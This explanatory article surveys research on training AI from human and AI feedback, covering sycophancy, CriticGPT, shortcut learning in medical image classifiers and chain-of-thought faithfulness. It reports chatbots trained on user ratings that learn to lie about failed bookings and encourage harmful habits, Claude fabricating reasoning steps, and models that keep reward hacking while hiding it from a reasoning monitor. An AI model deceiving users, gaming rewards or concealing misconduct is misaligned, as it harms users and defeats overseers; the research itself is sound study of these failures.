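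In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This may not be enough, because some of the people who suffered most from ChatGPT's constant agreement used it for hours every day, which would look like satisfaction in many usage statistics. OpenAI's chief executive said that even the version the company restored was too sycophantic. GPT-5, which replaced that version in August 2025, was less sycophantic, and some users complained that it was cold.

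### Users and trained annotators

Trained annotators are paid to follow written guidelines. They often compare several answers to the same question, usually one that someone else asked. Users rate answers to their own questions, often with an opinion already in mind, and only when they choose to. A user may know things that an annotator can't, such as whether the advice fixed her computer, but she will often rate the answer before trying it.

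*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chatbot partly on users' reactions. Users mark about 0.1% of messages with a heart. Meta trained a reward model to predict these hearts and combined it with two others, for helpfulness and safety, that had learned from annotators. In a live test, giving the heart reward a small weight increased hearts by 9.7%, and giving it three times that weight increased them by 28%. If the usual rate applied, the 28% increase was from about 100 hearts per 100,000 messages to about 128.

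The chatbot's scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Users rarely give a heart to a refusal, so the heart reward sometimes penalised good refusals. Users also tend to use hearts to end a conversation warmly, so with too much weight on the heart reward, the chatbot began to add endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!", a fault that is easy to spot. Han and colleagues recommend the smaller weight, which reduced helpfulness only slightly.

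Other faults would be much harder to see in an average. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users. When a booking system failed, the chatbot learned to tell users that their booking had gone through, because they couldn't see the error and rated the lie highly. In therapy-like conversations, some simulated users gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged harmful habits, such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users were like this, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage their habits, while behaving properly with everyone else.

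Language models played the users, and the researchers designed some of them to reward bad advice, so the experiment doesn't show how common this would be with real people. It does show that a small minority of users can shape how the trained model behaves towards them. Filtering the training data with another model helped in some cases, but in others it led to subtler manipulation.

Annotators can favour agreement too. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this makes a policy more sycophantic. Suppose a user states a false belief, and judges compare answers that agree with it to answers that correct it. If the reward model fits the judges' choices exactly, using the Bradley–Terry formula, its average preference for agreement is:

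bias = average of ln(share who prefer agreement / share who prefer correction)

If 60% of judges prefer the agreeing answer in each of three pairs, and only 10% do in a fourth, the bias is (3 × 0.41 − 2.20) / 4 = −0.25. The reward model therefore favours correction on average, although agreement won three of the four comparisons. If 30% had preferred agreement in the fourth pair, the bias would have been +0.09. One pair in which nearly all judges prefer the correction can thus outweigh several narrow wins for agreement.

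A small bias can have a large effect after training. Suppose every answer that agrees with a false belief scores 0.02 points higher than a correction, and the drift penalty is also 0.02, as in InstructGPT. The formula for the ideal policy multiplies the odds of agreement by e, or about 2.7. A model that agreed 20% of the time before training would agree 40% of the time afterward. One that started at 1% would reach only 2.7%, so a model that is already confident of the facts would still rarely agree.

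Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions where the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. Answers that corrected the user scored higher on average for most questions, but answers that agreed with the user scored higher for roughly 30–40%. Picking the highest-scoring of many answers made agreement more common on that 30–40% and less common on the rest.

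They conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who asks a question also rates the answers, because she is more likely than a stranger to believe a mistake in her question. They didn't test this. If they are right, thumbs-up ratings are a riskier reward than annotators' comparisons, and so are votes on Chatbot Arena, where visitors also judge answers to their own questions.

Besides flattery, models can please people with misleading language. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured four kinds, including empty rhetoric and true statements that give a false impression. RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%, and all four kinds became more common.

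### AI critics for human reviewers

If training favours errors that judges miss, helping judges catch more errors should improve the training. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI tried to help judges with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that writes comments on a program's faults.

Judging such comments is hard, since a reviewer who misses a bug can't tell that the critic has missed it too. So the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and describe each one. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered program, already knowing what a good critique should find. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train CriticGPT.

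OpenAI compared CriticGPT with contractors who reviewed code for ChatGPT's training. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique, but CriticGPT caught substantially more of the bugs inserted into the code. When the bugs were ChatGPT's own mistakes, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The human reviewers made fewer comments and sometimes didn't know the software library a program used.

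CriticGPT also flagged trivial problems and reported nonexistent bugs, both far more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more false ones. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's comments wrote more thorough critiques than contractors working alone, and their critiques contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's.

The critic also found problems in ChatGPT's training data. When it flagged an answer that one contractor had rated "flawless", another contractor read the answer with the critique and agreed in 24% of cases that the answer had a serious problem. Without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of "flawless" answers. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic flagged. If it had flagged half of the "flawless" answers, it would have exposed serious problems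 in 12% of all "flawless" answers. Some contractors may also have accepted critiques that were wrong.

McAleese and colleagues did not test whether reviewers with a critic produce a better policy, because running the whole training process twice would have cost too much. They assumed that catching more bugs would help, but warned that a critic could introduce consistent biases. If the same critic advises every reviewer, the reviewers may start to make the same mistakes, and those errors would no longer cancel out across reviewers.

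### False alarms

CriticGPT reviewed short pieces of code and was not suitable for everyday use. By late 2025, OpenAI had a successor that could search a whole project and run its code, and it was reviewing more than 100,000 proposed changes a day for outside developers. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they deliberately let it miss some bugs in order to raise fewer false alarms, because people stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. They wanted comments for which this value is high:

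value = chance it is right × cost saved − cost of checking it − chance it is wrong × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment saves an hour, checking any comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A comment with a 50% chance of being right then saves the programmer an average of 30 − 10 − 10 = 10 minutes. At a 25% chance, the programmer loses an average of 10 minutes, and the break-even point is 37.5%.

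At OpenAI, programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This measures approval, since a programmer may make a harmless change just to satisfy the reviewer, or ignore a correct comment. Trębacz and colleagues also report fewer later bug fixes, which is better evidence, though they give no figures. They worry that teams will treat a clean review as a guarantee.

They recommend a different balance for checkers that supply rewards during training, where missing a mistake is worse than a false alarm. But if such a checker flags anything unusual, it could make the model overly cautious, so they advise against using the same checker for both jobs.

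In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), giving AI overseers a detailed record of how the work was done reduced the share of flawed work they missed from 1.4% to zero, but raised the share of sound work they rejected from 39% to 60%. Among 1,000 items, half of them flawed, that means 7 fewer misses and 105 more false alarms, which is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 15 times as bad as a false alarm. Labelling each piece of evidence with the option it described reduced false alarms by up to 32 percentage points.

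People also have to catch the AI critic's mistakes. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos, including some assessments with planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. Even when they doubted an assessment, they often left their own ratings unchanged. They revised 21% of their ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right, so training on the revised ratings would have captured very little of what the experts noticed.

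## Image classifiers: correcting the evidence a system relies on

In the reading and coding tests, judges accepted wrong answers. Image classifiers can have a different fault, where they give the right answer but base it on a shortcut cue. Nobody can see this from the answers, and it does no harm until the classifier is used on images where the cue is missing or means something else.

### A pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals

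In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured its accuracy as an AUC, the chance that a random X-ray with pneumonia scores higher than a random X-ray without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.

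| New films from | AUC |
|---|---|
| Both hospitals, mixed together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Hospitals in Indiana, not used in training | 0.815 |

The mixture was much easier than either hospital alone because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's films showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's. Mount Sinai therefore supplied 91% of the films with pneumonia but only 20% of those without. Consider all pairs of one film with pneumonia and one without. A program that ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film puts 73% of these pairs in the right order (0.91 × 0.80) and ties on another 25%. Counting each tie as half correct gives an AUC of about 0.86.

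A network trained to tell the hospitals apart was right on more than 99.9% of films from each. One clue was the metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the film to show left and right, but it wasn't necessary. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH films into 49 regions, the network could identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty from any one of an average of 36 regions.

They then built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the two hospitals. When the pneumonia rate was 5% at both, the network's AUC was 0.739 on new films from those hospitals and 0.732 on films from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUCs were 0.899 and 0.641. The uneven split raised the AUC at the training hospitals and lowered it in Indiana, although the Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 films there showed pneumonia.

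Medical treatment can also leave marks on an image that a classifier uses as a shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that a detector of collapsed lungs had an AUC of 0.940 on X-rays with drains and 0.770 on X-rays without. It did worse on the patients who most needed it, since those with a drain had already been diagnosed. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites this result and describes signs of the same shortcut in MedCLIP, a newer model trained on images and reports. MedCLIP's AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a much smaller gap, but the drain labels were poor. Of the five X-rays the researchers inspected by eye, three had a drain that the labels missed.

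### Why feedback on answers leaves a shortcut in place

If two films, one from each hospital, show the same faint shadow, and that shadow is equally strong evidence of pneumonia at both, the odds of pneumonia are still about 43 times higher for the Mount Sinai film because pneumonia is so much more common there. A network that ignored the hospital would have a higher loss than one that used it, so training on these labels encourages the shortcut.

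Having a radiologist check the network's diagnoses makes no difference here, because she confirms correct diagnoses however the network reached them. More labelled films from the same two hospitals would only improve the network's estimate of the 43.

Labels can expose a shortcut if the training data include enough cases where it gives the wrong answer, which is why equal pneumonia rates helped. But developers have to know what to balance. Zech and colleagues found that a network could also tell, without error, whether an X-ray came from Mount Sinai's emergency department or its wards, which had different rates of pneumonia. They learned only afterwards that the departments used scanners from different manufacturers and that one kind of film was stored with its colours inverted.

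### Attribution maps and the expert's mask

Training on experts' rationales is called explanation-guided learning. The classic version compares the expert's marks with an attribution map, which scores each part of the image by how strongly it affected the output.

The simplest map shows the gradient, which is how much the output would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. For the two-weight program that judged moles, the gradient of the total is the two weights. In a deep network it differs from image to image, but calculus gives it for every pixel at once. Grad-CAM, a popular alternative, produces a blurry heat map because it uses the coarse grid of features in a late layer of the network.

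Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, put the gradient into the loss (this is Andrew Ross, not the Ross who worked on DAgger). Apart from a standard penalty on large weights, it is:

loss = prediction error + λ × sum over all pixels of (mask × gradient)²

The expert's mask is 1 for pixels that should not matter and 0 for the rest, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

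A classifier might have two inputs, a fracture line and a hospital stamp, both equal to 1 on a certain film. It relies on the fracture if the weights are 2 and 0, and on the stamp if they are 0 and 2. Either way the total is 2, the probability of a fracture is 88% and the prediction error is 0.13, so training on the label alone favors neither version. Suppose the radiologist marks the stamp as irrelevant, and the penalty is λ = 0.1 times the squared gradient of the total with respect to the stamp (a simplification, since the paper uses log probabilities). The first version has no penalty, and the second has a penalty of 0.1 × 2² = 0.4. This raises the second version's loss to 0.53, and training will move weight from the stamp to the fracture.

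Choosing λ is difficult because developers usually pick such settings by checking accuracy on held-out images, and those contain the same shortcut as the training images. Ross and colleagues recommend a value that makes the two parts of the loss about equal.

One test of the method used handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit during training but was random in the test. Accuracy fell to 55%, from 96% on ordinary digits, and masking the squares restored it. When nobody can supply a mask, another version of the method trains a second network with a penalty for relying on whatever the first relied on most, then a third, and so on, and an expert can choose among them. On the digits, the second network already had normal accuracy.

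### Sugar beet and agar

*Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) examines a real shortcut. A network learned to detect a leaf disease in discs cut from sugar beet leaves, using images that record many wavelengths of light. Its 99% accuracy seemed too good, since about half of the infected samples had no visible spots. Attribution maps showed that the network recognised infected samples by the agar, the nutrient jelly under the leaf, which reflected light differently when the leaf was diseased.

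A biologist decided that the background was never a valid reason, so the mask covered everything except the leaf. The researchers retrained the network with a penalty like Ross and colleagues', applied to a late layer instead of the pixels. They had no images free of the shortcut, so they made some by painting over the background:

| Test images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99% | 95% |
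| Background replaced by its average colour | 81% | 87% |
| Background replaced by the average colour of whole images | 50% | 82% |

Correction lowered accuracy on the original images by four points, but this doesn't count against the method, because a network can score higher on those images by using the agar. In the last row, the uncorrected network did no better than chance.

The correction worked less well on ordinary colour photographs, where the network did not completely ignore the background at any setting tested. Diseased tissue differs most from healthy tissue at wavelengths that such photographs don't record, so the network had less evidence of disease to use instead of the background. Experts can correct a network by marking what it should ignore, but only if the rest of the image contains useful evidence.

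Schramowski and colleagues also tried a cruder approach. They copied each training image, scrambled the part the network should ignore and kept the label. On pictures of clothing with telltale squares, one scrambled copy per image raised accuracy from 48% to 82%, and three copies raised it to 85%, the same as the penalty. This approach needs only the mask during training, not an attribution map.

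### The DFKI benchmark

If penalising the map and changing the images work equally well, the choice hardly matters. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, found that it matters a lot. Their study, from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), pasted ten kinds of clothing onto photographs and added one of three shortcuts:

- a coloured square in the upper left corner
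- a type of background, such as a particular kind of animal or vehicle
- a colour cast over the whole image

The shortcut matched the clothing in 50%, 80% or 95% of the 20,000 training images. In the main test, it matched in 10%, the rate expected by chance with ten classes. Because the researchers had pasted the clothing into the images, they had an exact mask for each one.

They trained two types of model, a convolutional network (ResNet18) that started from scratch and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) that had already learned from a large collection of photographs. To the usual prediction error they added λ times one of four terms:

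| Method | What the extra term asks for | What it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Name the clothing when the rest of the image is blank | Training images |
| Uncertainty | Give all ten classes equal probability when the clothing is covered | Training images |
| Invariance | Keep the attribution map off everything but the clothing | Explanation |
| Alignment | Make the map match the shape of the mask | Explanation |

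The two penalties on the explanation worked as intended, raising the share of the map that fell on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average. They raised accuracy in the test with random shortcuts by at most 1.6 points on average. Training on altered images raised that accuracy by up to 4.8 points but improved the maps less.

Sufficiency accounts for nearly all of the 4.8 gain. Uncertainty rarely helped, and combining all four terms was not reliably better than using the best one alone. Sufficiency worked best when the shortcut was a square or a background that nearly always matched the clothing. When the training images contained no shortcut, none of the methods made much difference. The transformer showed the same pattern, but it started from higher accuracy and had less room to improve. For each method, the researchers report results for the value of λ that did best with random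 shortcuts, so even these modest gains may be slightly overstated.

They also tested directly what the models relied on, by showing them either the clothing alone or the shortcut alone:

preference for the clothing = accuracy on clothing alone − accuracy on the shortcut alone

The uncorrected convolutional network did better on the coloured square than on the clothing, even when the square had matched only half of the training images. Sufficiency shifted the network towards the clothing most reliably, while the penalties on the explanation had smaller and less regular effects.

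### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if it points to the evidence a person would expect, and faithful if it shows what the decision depends on. A map that highlights the coloured square is implausible, but it is faithful if the network uses the square. Penalising the map directly trains the network to produce plausible explanations, in the hope that its decisions will also come to depend on the expected evidence.

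A network can rely on the hospital stamp even when the penalty is zero. Suppose it adds 2 points to its total whenever the stamp is brighter than 0.5, and the stamp's brightness on a film is 1. Making the stamp slightly darker doesn't change the total, so the gradient is zero, the map doesn't highlight the stamp, and the penalty is zero. Yet removing the stamp would take away 2 points and could reverse the diagnosis. Real networks are smoother than this, but training can flatten the output around the training images in many ways while the network still relies on the stamp.

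The DFKI results follow this pattern. Dembinsky and colleagues trained classifiers with penalties based on gradient maps, then produced maps with six methods. The penalties clearly improved the maps from the three gradient-based methods. They had weaker and less consistent effects on maps from the other three, which identify important parts of an image by hiding them and observing how the output changes.

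To measure faithfulness, the researchers erased pixels in the order given by the map. If a map is faithful, the decision should change soon when the top pixels are erased first, and later when the bottom ones are. In one case, with squares that matched 95% of the training images, the combined method made the convolutional network more accurate, less dependent on the square and more plausible in its maps, but the maps became less faithful. Dembinsky and colleagues think the maps had shifted towards the clothing more than the decisions had. If so, the network would still be using the square a little, but an expert inspecting the map would no longer see that. Explanations that a model writes in words can mislead in a similar way, as the next section describes.

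Faithfulness doesn't guarantee good reasons either. Sufficiency often lowered faithfulness while improving the decisions, and the uncorrected network's maps could score well on faithfulness by accurately highlighting a shortcut the network relied on.

### Shortcuts that a mask can't isolate

Neither approach fixed the colour cast. Blanking out everything except a shirt removes a coloured square, but the shirt itself is still tinted, so the network can still use the tint to predict the class. A penalty on the map has the same weakness, because the network can get the tint from the shirt's own pixels, where the expert wants the map to fall. A mask specifies which pixels the network should use, but not which property of those pixels it should ignore.

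Hospital X-rays probably have this problem too. If most regions of an NIH X-ray identify the hospital, outlining the lungs will exclude the metal marker but not the effects of the scanner and image processing on how the lungs appear.

Developers can sometimes remove such a cue if they can name it. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) dealt with the direction of the X-ray beam, front to back or back to front. In adversarial training, a second network learns to predict the direction from what the pneumonia detector computes, while the detector learns to make that prediction fail. The resulting detector did better at outside hospitals than an ordinary detector and than detectors trained with earlier methods for removing such cues. The method needed a label for the beam direction of each X-ray but no outlines. Again, it works only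 if somebody suspects the cue first.

### Radiologists' boxes on real X-rays

Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Learning from the Right Regions*, trained four networks on chest X-rays in which radiologists had drawn boxes around 14 kinds of abnormality. A film can show several at once, so each diagnosis had its own map and its own boxes. The penalty for each was:

penalty = 1 − (strong attribution inside the boxes / all strong attribution)

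If a quarter of the strong attribution for an enlarged heart lies outside the box around the heart, the penalty is 0.25. The attribution map doesn't have to fill the box to avoid a penalty, because a rectangle around a lesion also contains healthy tissue.

In one network, the share of the map inside the boxes rose from 14.0% to 62.5%, while the F1 score for the diagnoses went from 0.690 to 0.692. The other three networks' F1 scores changed by +0.037, −0.014 and +0.016. Each network was trained only once per setting, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

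This looks like the DFKI result, but it doesn't show whether the networks stopped using any shortcuts. The test films came from the same collection as the training films, so a shortcut would still work on them, and a network that stopped using one could have scored no better. Films from another hospital would be a more informative test.

### How well people can correct explanations

An expert who corrects saliency maps needs to be able to tell from them when something is wrong. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, checked this with two networks trained on NIH chest X-rays and tested at Stanford and in Hanoi. On 520 findings at Stanford, the brightest point of the better network's Grad-CAM map fell inside the radiologists' outline 57.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for radiologists who marked a single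 point.

A sensible-looking map also didn't mean that the diagnosis was correct. The researchers scored each map by how strongly it concentrated on the chest. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the abnormalities that one network reported were false alarms. Keeping only the half with the highest map scores reduced this to 50.3%, but keeping the half with the highest network confidence reduced it to 42.1%. On NIH films, selecting by map score made the results slightly worse. Adding the map score to a confidence-based error detector improved it negligibly at best. The score is crude, since a map that concentrates on the wrong part of the lung still scores well, and a radiologist might notice that error. But she would be unwise to accept a diagnosis just because the map looks right.

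People's corrections could also depend on what they have just seen. Nourani and colleagues reported in 2021 that people who first saw a system do well later relied on it too much. In *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (2025), Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues tested whether this kind of order effect makes corrections worse. They showed 713 people blurred photographs, each with a box where a classifier had supposedly found a face. Participants had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. There was no classifier, so the researchers could put the wrong boxes early, late or evenly through the task.

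The order in which people saw the errors made little difference. On hard images with a wrong box, the boxes of people who saw most of the errors early overlapped the wrong one by 19%, compared with 24% for the others. When the errors were split between two sessions, with a supposed update in between, order did not affect how much people agreed with the classifier.

The difficulty of the image mattered far more than the order of the images, so hard images are the bigger concern for developers. In the first experiment, participants' boxes covered 88% of the face on easy images and 62% on hard ones. They also covered more of the face when the classifier's box was right (80%) than when it was wrong (69%), partly because participants could get a perfect score with no effort by confirming a right box. However, the participants were recruited through Prolific and were looking for faces. A radiologist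 with more time and more confidence in her own judgment might behave differently.

### Learning from what the mask leaves visible

Tao and Shokri (2025), in *Machine Learning from Explanations*, report much larger gains from experts' marks. They argue that penalties fail partly because the two terms in the loss can pull the same weights in opposite directions. Their method alternates between two steps instead:

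1. The whole network trains on the labels as usual.
2. The network processes a copy of the image that shows only the marked evidence. An extra layer then learns to turn the features of the full image into the features of this copy, while the rest of the network stays fixed.

One test was to tell indigo buntings from blue grosbeaks, two blue birds that differ mainly in the size of the beak. The marks showed the beak. These are the average results with 60 training photographs:

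| Training | Ordinary photographs | Coloured square added to training photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 68% | 70% |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 75% | 73% |
| Tao and Shokri's method | 86% | 88% |

This agrees with the DFKI study more than it seems to. Like sufficiency, the method shows the network an image without the distracting parts, which changes what the network computes, whereas a penalty changes the map. The beak is also well suited to a mask because it is small, easy to outline and enough to classify the image.

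The networks were tiny, and the gain shrank with more data. On simple drawings of foxes and cats, adding boxes to the labels raised accuracy from 59% to 75% with 50 training images, but only from 88% to 92% with 1,500. Boxes can still be good value for small collections. At the crowd-work prices quoted in the paper, 1.2 cents for a label and 3.6 cents for a box, 100 drawings with both cost $4.80 and gave 80% accuracy, while 500 drawings with labels alone cost $6 and gave 75%. Boxes compare less favourably for X-rays, because hospitals already have millions of reports from which a program can extract labels, but a radiologist has to draw every box.

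## Reasoning models: what happens when written reasoning is graded

An attribution map shows a radiologist which part of an X-ray influenced a classifier's answer, but she has to guess why. A reasoning model seems to remove the need to guess, because it writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. If the chain of thought includes the sentence "this hospital treats most of the serious injuries, so a fracture is likely", she can strike out that sentence and say what is wrong with it, much as labellers marked the steps of mathematical solutions.

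Her correction helps only if that sentence influenced the answer, and many researchers assume that written reasoning does. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that of 1,000 recent papers that built chains of thought into a model or dataset, 244 also presented them as a way to understand the model. The figure was 16 of 42 for medical papers and 17 of 27 for papers on autonomous systems.

Models write their reasoning down because they can do only a limited amount of calculation in one step. They write down an intermediate result and read it back as part of their input (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). When developers reward only the final answer, notes that leave out half of the calculation get the same reward as complete ones if they lead to the same answer.

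### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a simple example of a model's explanation not matching its calculation. Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. They then traced the calculation through the model's features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts.

Two calculations ran in parallel. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other determined that the last digit was 5, because a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Numbers with the same last digit are ten apart, so this method gives the right answer if the estimate is off by no more than four.

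When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic without that guidance.

A teacher would give that explanation full marks. Suppose the estimate had been 88, so that Claude answered 85 and again described the school method. The teacher would probably say that Claude forgot to carry the 1, as a child might have, but Claude hadn't used carrying at all, and its error came from the estimate. Training on the teacher's comment might improve Claude's explanations of carrying without fixing the faulty estimate.

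Claude gave this explanation after its answer, so the example is weak evidence about reasoning that comes first. If a model writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" before it answers, it can use the 15 in later steps. Anthropic also examined this kind of reasoning. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, Claude did compute the square root of 64 along the way. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes wrote that it had done the calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. If the user suggested an answer to the cosine problem, Claude sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to it, and changing the suggestion changed the steps to match.

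Experts can't yet correct the calculation itself. Anthropic's method captured only a fraction of it, and people needed a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words. The calculation may also be unfamiliar to them. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes how another model, Llama 3.1 8B, adds numbers by representing them as positions on circles. The model even uses this method to work out which month comes six months after August, and Goodfire suspects that people don't do it that way.

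### Explanations that name the right fact

*NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026) compared models' explanations with their internal states on a larger scale. The questions required two facts, such as which country the director of the film *Persona* came from. The linking fact is that Ingmar Bergman directed it, and the answer is Sweden. Each model answered and then explained its answer. A second model picked the linking fact out of the explanation. The researchers then used a tool that describes internal states in words to check whether the same fact had appeared in the first model's internal states while it was answering.

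These are the results for questions that the models got right:

| Model | Questions answered correctly | Explanation names the true link | True link found inside the model | Link named in the explanation found inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2 billion weights | 7.1% | 58.0% | 48.3% | 48.4% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 16.6% | 74.0% | 58.5% | 60.8% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 22.3% | 77.8% | 64.9% | 68.8% |
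| Mistral, 7 billion | 21.2% | 70.2% | 52.9% | 51.1% |

For the largest Gemma model, 77.8% of the explanations named the true link, but the tool found that link inside the model for only 64.9% of the answers. So at least 12.9% of its right answers had a correct explanation that the tool couldn't confirm, though a film historian would have approved all of them. In some of these cases, the model may have learned to associate *Persona* directly with Sweden, without using the director.

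The tool may also have missed some links, so the explanations may be better than they look. But finding Bergman inside the model doesn't prove that the answer depended on him. The models are small and failed most of the questions, so the percentages may not apply to current systems.

### Tests with planted hints

A simpler kind of test doesn't require looking inside the model. Researchers add something to the question that changes the model's answer, then check whether the written reasoning mentions the addition. *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes an influential 2023 version, in which groups of similar questions differed in a biasing feature. The feature affected the answers, but none of the chains of thought mentioned it.

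*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) sets out a common design:

1. The model reasons about a multiple-choice question and picks an answer.
2. The researchers choose one of the other options at random and ask again, adding a sentence such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C."
3. They keep only the questions on which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. They count how many of those chains of thought acknowledge the hint.

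Suppose a model switches to the hinted option on 200 of 1,000 questions and mentions the professor in 80 of those cases, for a score of 40%. Some of the 200 switches may have nothing to do with the hint, because models don't always answer the same way twice. If this model would have changed its answer on 60 of the questions anyway, and those changes were spread evenly over three other options, about 20 of the switches to the hinted option were due to chance. If the model mentions the professor in none of those 20 cases, its score on the switches caused by the hint is 80 / 180, or 44%. Mentions can also mislead, since a model may bring up the professor without being influenced by him.

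By August 2025, "Anthropic and others" had concluded that chains of thought can be unfaithful, according to *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. But the results vary between models. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than similar models that hadn't learned to reason at length. That comparison used only one set of exam questions and one type of hint, in which the user suggests an answer.

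Other researchers change the reasoning instead of the question. *Lie to Me* describes tests in which researchers cut a Claude model's chain of thought short, inserted mistakes or reworded it. If the answer stays the same after they insert a mistake, the model probably wasn't relying on that part of the reasoning. The solution to Julia's boat problem contained such a case without anyone editing it. Its last written step gave 1.6 litres, but the model answered 16, so the answer can't simply have come from that step.

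*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* objects that a chain of thought can leave out a hint and still be faithful. The professor's opinion might lead a model to look for arguments in favour of C, and those arguments might then decide the answer. The written reasoning would be incomplete, but it would still have helped produce the answer. This seems right, so a low score on a hint test doesn't show that the written reasoning had no effect on the answer.

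For an expert who wants to correct the model, though, an omission can be almost as bad as an invention. She can rebut the arguments for C, but she can't see from the written reasoning that the model would have argued for B if the professor had preferred B.

### Penalising what the model writes

Written reasoning often reveals misconduct. In OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025), one language model read a second model's reasoning during programming tasks to look for reward hacking. This could be far more effective than monitoring only the second model's actions and outputs. GPT-4o could monitor o3-mini, a more capable model. That is encouraging for human experts, who may also have to supervise systems that are better than they are at the task.

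OpenAI tried subtracting points whenever the reader objected. A little of this training made the agents more capable and better behaved. With more of it, they kept hacking but stopped revealing it in their reasoning.

A small example shows how both results can come from the same reward. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a programming task, and its tests can't tell a reward hack from a real solution:

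| Attempts | Reward from the tests alone | Reward with a penalty for admitted hacks |
|---|---|---|
| 2 honest successes | 1 | 1 |
| 3 honest failures | 0 | 0 |
| 2 hacks that the reasoning mentions | 1 | 0 |
| 1 hack that the reasoning doesn't mention | 1 | 1 |

With GRPO, which compares each attempt with the group's average, the penalty lowers the advantage of an admitted hack from 0.77 to −0.77 and raises the advantage of every attempt that still earns a point from 0.77 to 1.29. Early in training, this mostly helps honest work, because honest successes outnumber silent hacks by two to one. But a silent hack gets the same advantage as an honest success, so if hacking works more reliably than solving the task, silent hacks will become more common as training continues.

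The model doesn't have to plan any of this. Some chains of thought happen not to mention the hack, and those get higher rewards. A human expert grading the reasoning would produce the same result unless she could recognise the hack in the program itself.

### Google's figures on penalised reasoning

In October 2026, Google published figures from a small training run in which a penalty for reward hacking also applied to the model's written reasoning. The run didn't contribute to any released model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

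During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

These percentages have different bases. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26% as the features associated with them, then for every 100 hacks at the start, the run looked like this:

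| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks that the reasoning mentions | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks that the reasoning doesn't mention | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

On this estimate, hacks the model discussed openly fell by only about 10%, while hacks it didn't mention quadrupled. The 61% drop is larger because it measures how often certain terms appeared, not how many hacks the model admitted to. The model may have discussed each hack more briefly. It may also have stopped writing about hacks it considered and rejected, which is reasoning a developer would want to keep.

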